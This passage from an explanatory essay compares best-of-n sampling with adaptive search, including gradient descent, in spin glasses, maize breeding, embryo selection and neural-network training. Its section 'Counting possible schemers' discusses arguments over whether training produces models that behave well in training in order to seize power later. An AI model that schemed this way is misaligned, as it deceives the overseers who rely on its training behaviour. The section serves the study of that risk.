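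Three draws are enough to show the separate effects of correlation and feedback. The expected maximum of three independent standard normal scores is 0.85. If the third candidate is a neighbour of the first, with a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the expected maximum falls to 0.76. If the searcher instead sees the first two scores and picks a neighbour of the better candidate, with the same correlation, it is 0.82. Feedback recovers most of the loss from correlation, but it needs many steps, each building on the last, to beat independent sampling.

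Spin glasses show the same trade-off on a large scale. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, a searcher divides n people into two groups. Every pair has a random number, normally distributed with variance 1/n, which is added to the score if the two are together and subtracted if they are apart. The scores have a standard deviation of √(n/2). If two divisions place a share q of the people in the same group, their scores have correlation (2q−1)², which is never negative. Moving one person out of 1,000 gives a correlation of 0.996, so changing a good division by one person gives another good division.

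In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, correlation between scores lowers the maximum but lets an adaptive search get close to it. By Slepian's inequality, the highest score cannot on average exceed what independent scores of the same spread would give, which is about 0.833n. Montanari (2026) reports in *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning* that the actual value is about 0.763n. For 1,000 people, that is 763 instead of 833. If the scores were independent, a million evaluations by any method would reach only about 109. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, algorithms can get as close as desired to the maximum for large n, in a time that grows only as a power of n, according to Gamarnik (2021) in *The Overlap Gap Property*.

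### Where efficient search stops

Correlated scores don't always make the peak reachable. *The algorithmic hardness threshold for continuous random energy models* (Addario-Berry and Maillard, 2018) finds the exact limit on reachable scores for a landscape between the random energy model and a spin glass. Each candidate is a string of N bits, and its score is the sum of N random contributions, one for each position. The contribution at each position depends on all the bits up to that point, so two strings that start with the same bits share the contributions at those positions and no others.

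A simple search works through the string in blocks. It tries every possible continuation for the next M bits, keeps the best and moves on. For blocks of ten bits and a string of 1,000, that takes about 100,000 evaluations. If a(t) is the variance of the contribution a fraction t of the way along the string, large enough blocks bring the score per bit as close as desired to

√(2 ln 2) · ∫ √a(t) dt,

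where the integral runs from 0 to 1. Addario-Berry and Maillard prove that any algorithm aiming higher than this needs a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with N, however it uses the earlier scores. The efficient search doesn't depend on being able to score unfinished strings. A modified version that scores only complete ones takes time proportional to N² instead of N.

The table shows the results of their formulas for three landscapes of 1,000 bits. All three have the same total variance and differ only in where it lies along the string. The second and third columns are approximations for long strings.

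| Variance per bit | Highest score | Limit of efficient search | Best of a million draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 in the first half, 0.2 in the second | 1,053 | 1,053 | 154 |
| 0.2 in the first half, 1.8 in the second | 1,177 | 1,053 | 154 |
| 0 until the last tenth, then 10 | 1,177 | 372 | 154 |

When the early bits matter most, a good opening leads to the best strings, and efficient search reaches the top. When the late bits matter most, the best strings tend to have mediocre openings. Efficient search then stops about 11% short of the top, because it would have to explore exponentially many of these openings to find the right one. If all the variance is in the last few bits, the opening is almost useless for predicting a string's value, and the landscape approaches the random energy model.

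Addario-Berry and Maillard also use their landscape to approximate spin glasses. In this approximation, efficient search reaches the top if the score depends on pairs of spins, as in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, but not if it depends on groups of three or more. Researchers expect the same of the spin glasses themselves.

### The overlap gap property

Spin glasses have no such tree of openings, and researchers have proved limits on optimising them only for particular classes of algorithm. Most of these proofs use the overlap gap property. As Gamarnik defines it, a problem has this property if any two solutions within a set margin of the optimum are either at most ν₁ apart or at least ν₂ apart, where ν₁ < ν₂. When pairs of both kinds exist, the near-optimal solutions form separate clusters.

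Separate clusters aren't enough to make an algorithm fail, because it has to find only one. The proof compares solutions to different versions of a random problem. It starts with one version and replaces its random numbers a few at a time until the result is independent of the original. The proof requires a stronger form of the property, in which near-optimal solutions to any two of these versions are also either at most ν₁ or at least ν₂ apart, and near-optimal solutions to the first and last versions are always at least ν₂ apart.

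An algorithm is stable here if its answer moves by less than ν₂ − ν₁ whenever the problem changes by one such step. If all of a stable algorithm's answers were near-optimal, their distance from its first answer would start at 0, end at ν₂ or more, and have to jump from ν₁ or less to ν₂ or more in a single step. A stable algorithm's answer can't move that far in one step, so at least one of its answers isn't near-optimal.

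The argument shows that several broad classes of algorithm cannot find near-optimal solutions on spin glasses with the property. One class calculates its answer with low-degree polynomials in the problem's random numbers, and Gamarnik describes it as arguably the strongest known class of efficient algorithms for such problems. The argument also covers Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise, but only for running times proportional to the size of the problem. Gamarnik thinks it plausible that much longer runs also fail, but nobody had proved this. The theorem does not cover best-of-n, because a small change in the scores can make a completely different draw the winner. Best-of-n still fails on these landscapes, for the usual reason that near-optimal candidates are exponentially rare.

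The search for cliques shows how far a method can get before it meets such a barrier. Suppose each pair of members in a club know each other with probability 1/2, and the task is to find a large group who all know each other. A naive method picks one member, then someone that member knows, then someone both of them know, and so on. Each choice halves the pool of candidates, so in a club of a million the method finds a group of about 20. Random sets of 20 members would all know each other only once in 2¹⁹⁰ draws, or about 10⁵⁷. As the club grows, the largest group approaches twice the size that the naive method finds. Richard Karp asked in 1976 for an efficient algorithm that finds groups substantially larger than half the maximum size, and Gamarnik reports that the problem was still open in 2021. For a closely related problem, versions of the overlap gap property that compare many solutions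 at once begin to hold just above half the maximum size.

Such matches led many researchers to treat the property as evidence that no efficient algorithm exists. Li and Schramm (2024), in *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property*, give a counterexample. Finding the shortest path between two points in a random network has the property, yet textbook algorithms solve it quickly. A class of yes-or-no equations also has the property, and Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, solves them easily. Li and Schramm also point out that the usual proofs exclude only stable algorithms that almost never fail, though one that succeeds half the time would often be good enough. For some problems, including the clique problem, later proofs also exclude less reliable stable algorithms.

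The shortest-path example also shows that a landscape depends on how the searcher represents the candidates. *Overlap Analysis of the Shortest Path Problem* (2025) finds that local search fails when each candidate is a single path but succeeds when each candidate is a tree of paths from the starting point to every other point. The network is the same in both cases, but the candidates have different neighbours and scores.

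One of these problems, the symmetric binary perceptron, also bears on whether search and sampling find the same kind of solution. The task is to choose N values of +1 or −1 so that a set of random weighted sums all stay within fixed limits. All solutions are equally good, but nearly all are isolated, with no other solution nearby, so independent sampling would almost certainly return an isolated one if it ever succeeded. According to Gamarnik, efficient algorithms nevertheless appear to find solutions when the sums are few compared with N. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) proves the result in its title without using the overlap gap property. A stable algorithm that reliably solves the problem must therefore often return one of the rare solutions that aren't isolated, which best-of-n would almost never produce.

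## Selective breeding: selection repeated over generations

The landscapes so far were mathematical models. Selective breeding is a real adaptive search, and one breeding experiment has more than a century of records. Breeders test a population, keep the best plants or animals as parents, then test the offspring and choose again. This is the oldest form of evolutionary search, and people now use language models to write and revise programs in the same way.

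### The breeder's equation

Breeders predict the result of one generation with a short formula called the breeder's equation:

R = h²·S.

S is the selection differential, the amount by which the chosen parents' average exceeds the average of the whole population. R is the response, the amount by which their offspring's average exceeds that same population average. The heritability h² is the share of the parents' advantage that the offspring inherit. It is usually below 1, since some plants score well because of good soil or a lucky measurement.

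A single generation is therefore best-of-n, except that the breeder keeps a top share instead of one winner and the offspring inherit only part of the gain. In a normally distributed population, the top fifth averages 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. With a heritability of 0.5, their offspring average 0.70 standard deviations above that same mean.

In the second generation, the breeder draws from the offspring, whose whole distribution has shifted. If each generation varies as widely as the one before and heritability stays the same, each round adds another 0.70, so the total gain grows in proportion to the number of plants tested. Under best-of-n, the gain grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of that number. The formula doesn't predict how long the variation will last.

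### The Illinois maize experiment

In 1896, C.G. Hopkins at the University of Illinois began selecting maize for the oil and protein content of its kernels. He founded four strains from one variety, Burr's White: high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. Dudley (2007) reports in *From Means to QTL* that the breeders analysed individual ears and, for most of the experiment, kept about one in five as parents of the next generation, most recently 12 out of 60. By 2005 the high-oil strain had gone through 106 generations.

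The table gives average contents as a share of kernel weight. The starting values and the last values for the two high strains come from Dudley. The generation 50 values come from Leng and Woodworth's *Illinois chemical strains*, and the last values for the two low strains come from *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*.

| Strain | Start | Generation 50 | About generation 100 |
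|---|---|---|---|
| High oil | 4.7% | 15.4% | 22.4% |
| Low oil | 4.7% | 1.0% | 1% |
| High protein | 10.9% | 19.5% | 26.9% |
| Low protein | 10.9% | 4.9% | 4% |

*Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels* reports levels of 20% oil and 32% protein in the high strains. Dudley's figures are probably better for comparing generations, because they come from repeated trials in which different generations were grown side by side.

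After 61 generations, the gap between the high and low strains was 34 times the original population's "phenotypic standard error", as Dudley calls it, for oil and 19 times for protein. This term probably means the standard deviation among the original ears, which would be 0.41 percentage points for oil and 1.04 for protein. By generation 100, the high-oil strain would then have risen by about 43 of these standard deviations and the high-protein strain by about 15.

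If oil and protein content were normally distributed, a single round of selection would need about 10⁴⁰⁰ plants to find one with that much oil, and about 10⁵³ to find one with that much protein. At 60 ears a generation, the breeders of one strain would have analysed about 6,000 ears in 100 generations. The best of 6,000 ears from the original population would have been about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, with 6.2% oil. Breeding also produced a whole population at the new level, whereas best-of-n would have found one plant.

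Nobody knows whether the normal curve holds so far out, but the odds can also be estimated from genes. Using data up to generation 90, Dudley and his colleague Lambert estimated that the high-oil and low-oil strains differed in 69 "effective factors", roughly genes of equal effect, and that the oil-raising versions made up 22% of the copies in Burr's White. A plant has two copies of each gene, so the chance that all 138 copies in a random original plant raise oil is 0.22¹³⁸, or about 10⁻⁹¹. For protein, with 173 factors and a share of 32%, it is about 10⁻¹⁷¹. The two methods disagree about which strain is more improbable, so none of these exponents is reliable, but even the smallest implies 10⁵³ plants.

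### Why the gains continued

Recombination, the reshuffling of the parents' genes in their offspring, explains much of this. In the model with 69 genes, an average original plant has about 30 oil-raising copies out of 138, and only about one in two trillion has 69 or more. Breeders don't have to find such a plant, because mating combines oil-raising versions from different parents. The chosen ears only need to carry each of these versions slightly more often than the rest. Once the versions make up half of all copies, the *average* plant has 69. Breeders score only whole ears, but over many generations they get much of the benefit that tsvibt calculated for selecting parts separately.

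Without reshuffling, repeated selection would soon gain very little. Suppose a breeder could draw unlimited samples from the top fifth of the original population, then from the top fifth of that group, and so on 100 times. The last samples would come from the top 1/5¹⁰⁰ of the original distribution, which on a normal curve begins 17.7 standard deviations above the mean. Each round would add less than the one before because candidates far out in a normal tail have nearly the same score; among those above ten standard deviations, the spread is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The protein strain rose slightly less than 17.7 standard deviations, but the oil strain rose more than twice as far, even though its plants inherited only part of their parents' advantage.

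The Illinois breeders had plenty of variation to select from. A 1929 analysis cited by Dudley found that ears in the high strains varied more in absolute terms as selection went on. Between generations 69 and 98, researchers found no significant change in genetic variation for the selected trait in either high strain. Heritability in the high-oil strain fell from 0.50 in the first nine generations to 0.08 in generations 59 to 88, but the gain per generation fell only from 0.22 to about 0.16 percentage points. By the breeder's equation, the chosen ears must have exceeded their generation's average by roughly 2 points in the later period, against 0.44 in the earlier one, which was possible because the ears differed more.

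The genetic evidence fits the idea that many genes each have a small effect. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* describes an analysis of descendants of a cross between the high-oil and low-oil strains at generation 70. The analysis found at least 50 places in the genome that contributed to the difference in oil content, and none accounted for more than 2% of it.

Researchers disagree about how much else contributed. Walsh argued in 2004 that the results cannot be explained without new mutations, and other experiments make that plausible. Flour beetles selected for weight kept responding for 130 generations, and *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection* reports that new mutations best explain why they still varied. *Standing variation and new mutations both contribute to a fast response* found that even inbred maize, which breeders treat as genetically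 fixed, responded to selection on flowering time within seven generations.

Dudley thinks mutation probably helped but mattered less than the many genes already present and the interactions between them. When a gene's effect depends on other genes, a version of it that did nothing in Burr's White may become useful after those other genes have changed. His evidence is that crosses between the high-oil and low-oil strains contained less oil than the average of their parents, which shouldn't happen if the genes' effects add up. Part of the protein gain came from better growing conditions. After the breeders began adding nitrogen fertiliser in generation 53, the high-protein strain's gain rose from 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points a generation.

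### Floors, reversals and side effects

The two low strains made no progress after generation 76. Oil content cannot fall below zero, which was only 11 standard deviations below the starting population's mean. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* puts the low-oil strain at almost 0% and suggests that the low-protein strain had reached the minimum a seed needs to be viable. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* attributes the halt in the low-oil strain to the difficulty of measuring such small amounts of oil.

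After 48 generations, the breeders reversed the direction of selection in part of each strain to test whether the strains had run out of genetic variation. Three of the four reversed strains seemed to respond within two generations, and later trials showed significant progress in all four. A breeding population is less likely to get stuck at a local optimum than a hill climber that keeps only one candidate, because rejected gene variants can persist in the population at low frequency.

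Selection for oil or protein also changed the rest of the kernel. Between generations 67 and 99 of the high-protein strain, protein rose from 22.8% to 26.9% of kernel weight and starch fell from 32.7% to 23.4%. When protein takes up a larger share, other components must take up less, but starch fell by more than twice as much as protein rose. In the high-oil strain, starch fell from 43.5% to 33.6% between generations 65 and 100. Dudley concludes that it will be difficult to raise oil or protein further without losing starch.

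Best-of-n would probably have had the same side effects, at least for starch. In crosses between the high and low strains, lines with more protein also had much less starch, so picking the highest-protein plants in one enormous round would have selected low-starch plants too.

More generally, breeding and best-of-n should give similar outcomes if the effects of genes are small and add up. Each generation of selection then multiplies the odds of finding a given version of a gene by a factor that depends on its effect, and picking the highest scorers from a huge original population changes the odds in the same way. At equal oil content, a large bred population and the winners of best-of-n would carry each version at about the same frequency. The real strains differ from the winners because they are small populations. By generation 70, the inbreeding coefficient exceeded 0.8 in all four strains,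 on a scale where 1 means that both copies of every gene descend from the same ancestral copy. Many versions unrelated to oil or protein must have become universal within a strain by chance, so its plants are far more alike than separate winners of best-of-n would be. Gene interactions and new mutations also widen the difference.

### Selecting embryos once or repeatedly

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied the same arithmetic to people in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They considered parents who create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and implant the one with the highest predicted intelligence. Their estimates, quoted in Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, put the average gain over a random embryo at 11.5 IQ points for the best of 10, 18.8 for the best of 100 and 24.3 for the best of 1,000. Each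 figure is the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution, multiplied by 7.5 points, the standard deviation they assumed among a couple's embryos. The population's standard deviation is 15 points. They assumed that common genetic variants with additive effects account for half the population's variance in IQ, that half of that additive variance is found among siblings, and that a test could measure the variants' total effect without error.

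They also discussed iterated embryo selection, which Shulman first described in 2009, according to the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) quotes the procedure, in which a laboratory selects the best embryos, turns their stem cells into sperm and eggs in six months or less, crosses these to make new embryos, and repeats the cycle.

If every round of 1-in-10 selection added the same 11.5 points, five rounds would add 57.5 and ten would add 115. For a fair comparison, we also have to count the embryos in the last family and in every family it descends from. If no two parents are ever related, five rounds require 31 families of ten embryos and ten rounds require 1,023.

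| Rounds of 1-in-10 selection | Founding donors | Embryos tested | Gain if every round adds 11.5 | Gain from one round with as many embryos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 310 | 57.5 | 21.7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,230 | 115 | 28.9 |

To gain 57.5 points in one round, a couple would need about 10¹⁴ embryos, and to gain 115, more than 10⁵².

The number of donors grows quickly because each selected embryo needs two unrelated parents. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledged that a smaller pool leads to inbreeding, and that countering it would divert selection to removing harmful recessive genes. Choosing fewer parents increases the gain per round but loses useful variants sooner. The procedure also faces a practical obstacle because it depends on reliably making human sperm and eggs from embryonic stem cells.

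Inaccurate prediction limits the gain even from one round of selection. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* calculates that a perfect reading of common variants would give 9 points for the best of 10, and that the best predictor available in 2016 would give about 3. After allowing for embryos lost during IVF, it estimates feasible gains of 0.39 and 0.68 points in two groups of patients. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses a within-family heritability of 0.14, which implies about 6 points for the best of 10 if the predictor captures all of it. Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work* reports that the sibling with the highest predicted height was the tallest in only 7 of 28 real families, and was shorter than the family's average in five.

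Repetition makes these errors more serious. A genetic predictor mostly uses markers that people tend to inherit together with the variants that affect the trait, and each round of recombination breaks some of those links. The assumption of additive effects is also based on data from people within the ordinary range, and 115 points above the mean is nearly eight population standard deviations. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* argues that harmful side effects are unlikely because genes for desirable traits tend to go together, but that evidence comes from the same range.

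The Illinois breeders measured the oil in each generation's kernels, so their score could not diverge from the oil content they wanted. In iterated embryo selection, the embryos don't grow up between rounds, so nobody can check the predicted gains until the last embryos have grown into people old enough to test.

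## Training a neural network: gradient descent against guessing the weights

Unlike breeders, who select among whatever variation chance provides, people who train neural networks can calculate which change would help. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which number from thousands to trillions. To train a network from scratch, engineers set the weights at random and then use gradient descent to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors on training examples. The usual form, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. The best-of-n alternative is to draw whole sets of weights at random until one fits the training data. Researchers have tried this on very small networks to test whether gradient descent is just a faster way to reach the networks that guessing would find.

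### How rare a trained network is

A classifier that answered yes or no by coin flip would label all n training examples correctly with probability 1/2ⁿ. Fitting 32 examples would take about four billion tries, and fitting 600 examples with ten possible labels would take 10⁶⁰⁰. Networks with random weights don't behave like coins, but the number of tries still grows exponentially with the number of examples. This is why Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, restricted their guessing experiments to two classes and at most 32 training images.

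The numbers are far larger for language models. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. They started from its trained weights and moved in random directions until the model's predictions had changed by 0.01 nats of KL divergence, then used the distances to calculate the volume of the region within that limit. By their estimate, random initial weights have a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in this region. That is about 1.2 billion bits of selection, compared with about 20 bits from picking the best of a million samples.

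This figure is the chance of matching one particular network's behaviour, and many other networks may be equally good. The method also tends to underestimate volumes. Its simplest version is usually too low by millions of orders of magnitude, and Scherlis and Belrose don't know how close their improved version comes to the true volume. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that such estimates count only the networks reachable in a straight line from the centre of the region. Even if the exponent were a thousand times too large, the chance would still be one in 10^360,000, so direct sampling is hopeless for ordinary networks trained from scratch.

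### The volume hypothesis

Even if guessing is impossible in practice, gradient descent might produce the same kind of network as guessing would. Large networks can fit their training data in many ways, some of which fail badly on new examples. According to the volume hypothesis, among the networks that fit the training data, those that do well on new examples fill much more of weight space than those that do badly. If so, training finds good networks because they take up most of the available space.

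Scherlis and Belrose distinguish several versions. In the strongest, the probability of ending at a given set of weights depends only on the initial distribution and the loss. They think this is probably false for real networks. They find a weaker version more plausible, in which the probability of ending in each separate low-loss region is proportional to its volume, but some points within a region may be more likely than others.

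In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each. The network learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits using 10,000 images from the MNIST collection. They trained it a million times from different random weights and recorded how each trained network labelled the same 100 new images. There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images as even or odd, yet a few tens of these accounted for 90% of the trained networks. The same labellings dominated their estimate of what guessing the weights at random would produce. The average error was 1.88% for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and 1.61% for guessing.

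However, Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process instead of guessing weights, and this approximation is exact only for infinitely wide networks. The agreement is also less surprising than the figure of 10³⁰ makes it seem, because only about 167,000 labellings contain three errors or fewer. They found that some images were much more likely to be misclassified than others. Any two methods that are 98% accurate and fail on the same difficult images would produce many of the same labellings.

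Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, guessed the weights of LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 weights. The network had to separate two classes of image, either MNIST digits or small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, after seeing between 2 and 32 training images. Their "guess and check" procedure drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 until a network labelled all the training images correctly. The guessed networks' accuracy on new images was close to that of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but only when the networks compared had similar losses. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD did much better when losses were not matched, because most guessed networks had higher losses.

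### Separating the optimiser from the architecture

Peleg and Hein traced the match between SGD and guessing to the starting weights. They repeated the experiment with the digits 0 and 7, using 16 training images and 2,000 networks for each method. With weights drawn between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guessing 82.8%. When they started SGD from the smaller weights that engineers normally use, it reached 96.3%. Large weights give large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly, and SGD almost stops changing the weights. Guessing doesn't benefit from smaller weights, because rescaling a layer of this network doesn't change the labels it predicts.

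They also ran SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the training data, and nearly all of them then did better on new images. Networks as good as those SGD finds must therefore take up only a small part of the weight space that fits so few training examples.

This result bears on Garrabrant's question if we treat training accuracy as the proxy score and accuracy on new images as the true value. At the same perfect proxy score, local search produced better networks than random sampling, the opposite of what he feared. This is partly because SGD keeps reducing the loss after every label is right, which moves the boundary between the classes away from the training images. But SGD also did better at equal loss when Peleg and Hein stopped it after one pass through the data. Because the new images came from the same collection as the training images, the experiment gives little evidence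 about how the two kinds of network would differ in unfamiliar situations.

How SGD compares with guessing also depends on the network's architecture, including its width and depth. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, making the network wider improved SGD but left guessing about the same, so they attribute that benefit to the optimiser. Adding layers made guessing worse and didn't help SGD, which they attribute to the architecture. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) studied matrix factorisation, a simple mathematical stand-in for a network. They proved that guessing gets worse there as width increases and better as depth increases. Peleg and Hein measured the opposite effect of depth, so there is probably no general rule for how depth affects guessing.

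All the guessing experiments used very few training images, and the results may change with more data. Yang and colleagues reported in 2026 that on larger training sets, typical low-loss networks often did at least as well on new data as carefully trained ones. To connect the two sets of results, *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) studied ten-class problems with 30, 300 and 600 training images. The networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1.

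The study used the Wang–Landau algorithm because direct guessing would have been impossible. The algorithm walks randomly through weight settings and avoids accuracy levels it has already visited often, so it reaches rare levels that guessing would never find. How strongly it has to avoid each level gives the relative volume of weight settings at that level. The longest run took 645 hours.

The table gives their accuracy on new images for the smallest of three architectures. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of clothing pictures. The last column, calculated from their figures, divides the error rate of a typical random network that fits the training data by the error rate of one trained with gradient descent.

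| Dataset | Training images | Typical random network | Gradient descent | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as data increases. The gap in accuracy did shrink, from 30 to 14 percentage points on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST, but such a gap tends to shrink anyway when both methods approach 100%. Measured by the ratio of error rates, gradient descent's advantage grew on MNIST and shrank only on Fashion-MNIST. The table uses gradients computed from all the training images at once. With small batches, the gap in percentage points widened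 between 300 and 600 images in three of their six comparisons. It is therefore still unknown whether typical networks that fit the training data become as accurate as trained ones at ordinary data sizes.

### Progress behind a flat loss curve

Gradient descent can be mistaken for blind guessing, for example on a sparse parity task. Each example in this task is a string of n bits, labelled by whether the number of ones in k hidden positions is odd or even. Someone who knows all but one of the hidden positions still can't predict the label better than chance, so partial solutions seem worthless.

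Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained several kinds of network on such tasks. The loss stayed almost flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly, as it would if SGD had moved at random until it hit the answer. But the weights made steady progress throughout the flat period, because the gradient was slightly larger for those attached to the hidden positions, and many small steps added up.

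We can calculate this difference for a single artificial neuron that switches on when most of its 51 input bits are +1 rather than −1. Suppose four of the bits determine the label, which is also +1 or −1, and training rewards agreement between the neuron's output and the label. At the start, the average gradient has a magnitude of about 0.00115 for each of the four relevant weights and 0.00007 for each of the other 47. Gradient descent therefore pushes the relevant weights about 16 times as hard, although the neuron's predictions are still almost useless.

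The push is hard to detect because individual examples vary so much. It takes about 400,000 examples for the signal to equal the noise, and about six million for it to be four times as large. There are only 249,900 ways to choose four positions out of 51, so SGD isn't much faster on this task than trying each choice in turn, though it works by a different mechanism. Barak and colleagues likewise found that the number of training steps grows roughly as n raised to a power that increases with k, close to a theoretical limit for algorithms that learn from noisy averages. Guessing all the weights of a network would be a much larger search than guessing four positions.

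### Random guessing around pretrained weights

Guessing becomes practical if it starts from a network that gradient descent has already trained. Language models go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict large amounts of text, and then post-training, which improves them on particular tasks. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) replaced post-training with a method they call RandOpt. It makes N copies of a pretrained model, adds different random noise to the weights of each, scores every copy on a small set of training problems and keeps the best K. These K models answer each new question by majority vote.

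RandOpt is best-of-n over weights, except that it keeps several of the best samples instead of one. Its base distribution covers a small region around the pretrained weights. A typical run draws N = 5,000 samples and keeps the best K = 50, or the top 1%, which is about 6.6 bits of selection.

The researchers tested RandOpt on Qwen, Llama and OLMo 3 models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. With K = 50 and the same amount of training computation, RandOpt mostly matched or beat three standard methods. Two of these, PPO and GRPO, are forms of reinforcement learning. The third, evolution strategies, repeatedly moves the weights towards random changes that scored well. The copies don't depend on one another, so RandOpt can run them all at once. On 200 processors, a run with N = 2,000 and K = 50 took 3.2 minutes and brought a 7-billion-weight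 OLMo model to 70% on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle.

The vote accounts for much of this. In the main comparison, RandOpt used 50 answers per question, while PPO and GRPO used one. When Gan and Isola gave the standard methods 50 votes too, all three methods reached about 79% on Countdown with the OLMo model. RandOpt did substantially worse with one answer per question (K = 1) than with 50. Better formatting explains another part. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 3-billion-weight Qwen model reached 86.7% with RandOpt. Of this, 19.0 points came from problems the original model had answered correctly but in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from problems it had answered incorrectly.

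RandOpt depends on how many models with similar weights perform better than the original. Gan and Isola found that in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the share of random changes that improved performance rose steadily with size. RandOpt failed to improve a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights and helped a 0.5-billion-weight Qwen model only a little, but its results improved rapidly from about 1.5 billion weights. Without pretraining, its results stayed near zero at every size they tried.

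Their explanation is that pretraining on varied data brings the weights close to those of many specialists, models that are better at one task and often worse at others. They reproduced this in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. After pretraining on several kinds of curve, random changes to the weights produced many different continuations, some of which fitted a new straight line well. Without pretraining, the changes had almost no effect. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network already predicted them almost perfectly, so guessing did not help.

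The results level off as N increases, which Gan and Isola take as a possible sign that further progress requires leaving the neighbourhood. Their July 2026 follow-up, *Iterative RandOpt*, does this by training a single model on the answers of the best copies after each round of guessing. The next round starts from that model, which makes the method an adaptive search, like breeding. Four rounds brought a 7-billion-weight OLMo model to 92.87% on GSM8K, while evolution strategies levelled off just below 89% with the same amount of computation. The final model answers without a vote.

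### Counting possible schemers

The counting argument about AI risk depends on what training samples from. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training as a way to gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (2023), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines whether training is likely to produce one. Almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to behave well in training, whereas a well-behaved model that isn't scheming needs a more particular kind of goal. According to the counting argument, most high-scoring models are therefore schemers, so training will probably find one.

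The strict version assumes that training selects high-scoring models roughly in proportion to some measure of how many there are, and that schemers are the majority *by the same measure*. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version, in which there are many ways to be a schemer and nobody has given a good reason why training would avoid them all. That version doesn't require training to resemble sampling closely, but it only justifies taking the possibility of scheming seriously. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for ordinary training of capable models that have goals and understand their situation.

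Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning predicts neural networks can't learn, because far more of the functions that fit the training data fail on new examples than succeed. In the experiment by Mingard and colleagues, only about one in 10²⁵ labellings of the new images has three errors or fewer, yet the trained networks averaged fewer than two errors. Counting every possible function equally therefore gives a very wrong prediction, and Belrose and Pope see no better reason to count every possible goal equally.

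Belrose and Pope need only the premise that equal counting is unjustified to show that the strict argument fails, and the evidence supports them. But their example doesn't refute an argument based on volume in weight space. Randomly guessed networks also do much better than chance on new images, so we can correctly predict that networks can learn by counting by volume. To conclude that scheming is *unlikely*, Belrose and Pope would also need the premise that either schemers fill little of the high-scoring weight space or gradient descent steers away from them strongly enough to outweigh their volume.

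The number of goals is weak evidence about volume. If there were a billion possible schemers for every other high-scoring model, schemers would have an advantage of 30 bits. But if each schemer also took 30 more bits to specify, it would fill about a billionth as much volume as each of the other models, and the advantage would disappear. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that specifying even a small language model takes over a billion bits, so a difference of 30 bits in either direction is easy to imagine.

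Nobody has measured the volume of weight space that schemers fill. The nearest evidence in Scherlis and Belrose's work comes from an image classifier they trained to fit its training data but fail on certain other images. At the end of training, it filled a smaller volume than a normally trained classifier, so at least this kind of hidden failure took extra information to specify. But a schemer's good behaviour in training would follow from its goal, so scheming might need less extra information than a separate list of failures.

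The starting point also matters. Post-training begins from pretrained weights, and *Neural Thickets* found that the models around such weights depend on what the pretraining data contained. A counting argument about post-training should therefore consider only the volume of weight space that training can reach from those weights. Schemers may be more or less common there than among all possible networks.

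## Planning with a model of the world

A trained network can also supply the landscape for another search. A world model is a network that predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. A planner can run the model one step at a time to predict where a series of actions leads, which researchers call a rollout, and then score the predicted result, for example by its distance from a goal. Planning is the search for the series of actions with the best predicted score. Each candidate is a complete plan, so if a plan has 50 steps with two motor commands each, the landscape has 100 dimensions.

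Robots usually carry out only the first action or two of a plan, then observe the new state and plan again. This is called model predictive control, and it limits the effect of any one wrong prediction.

### Three planners

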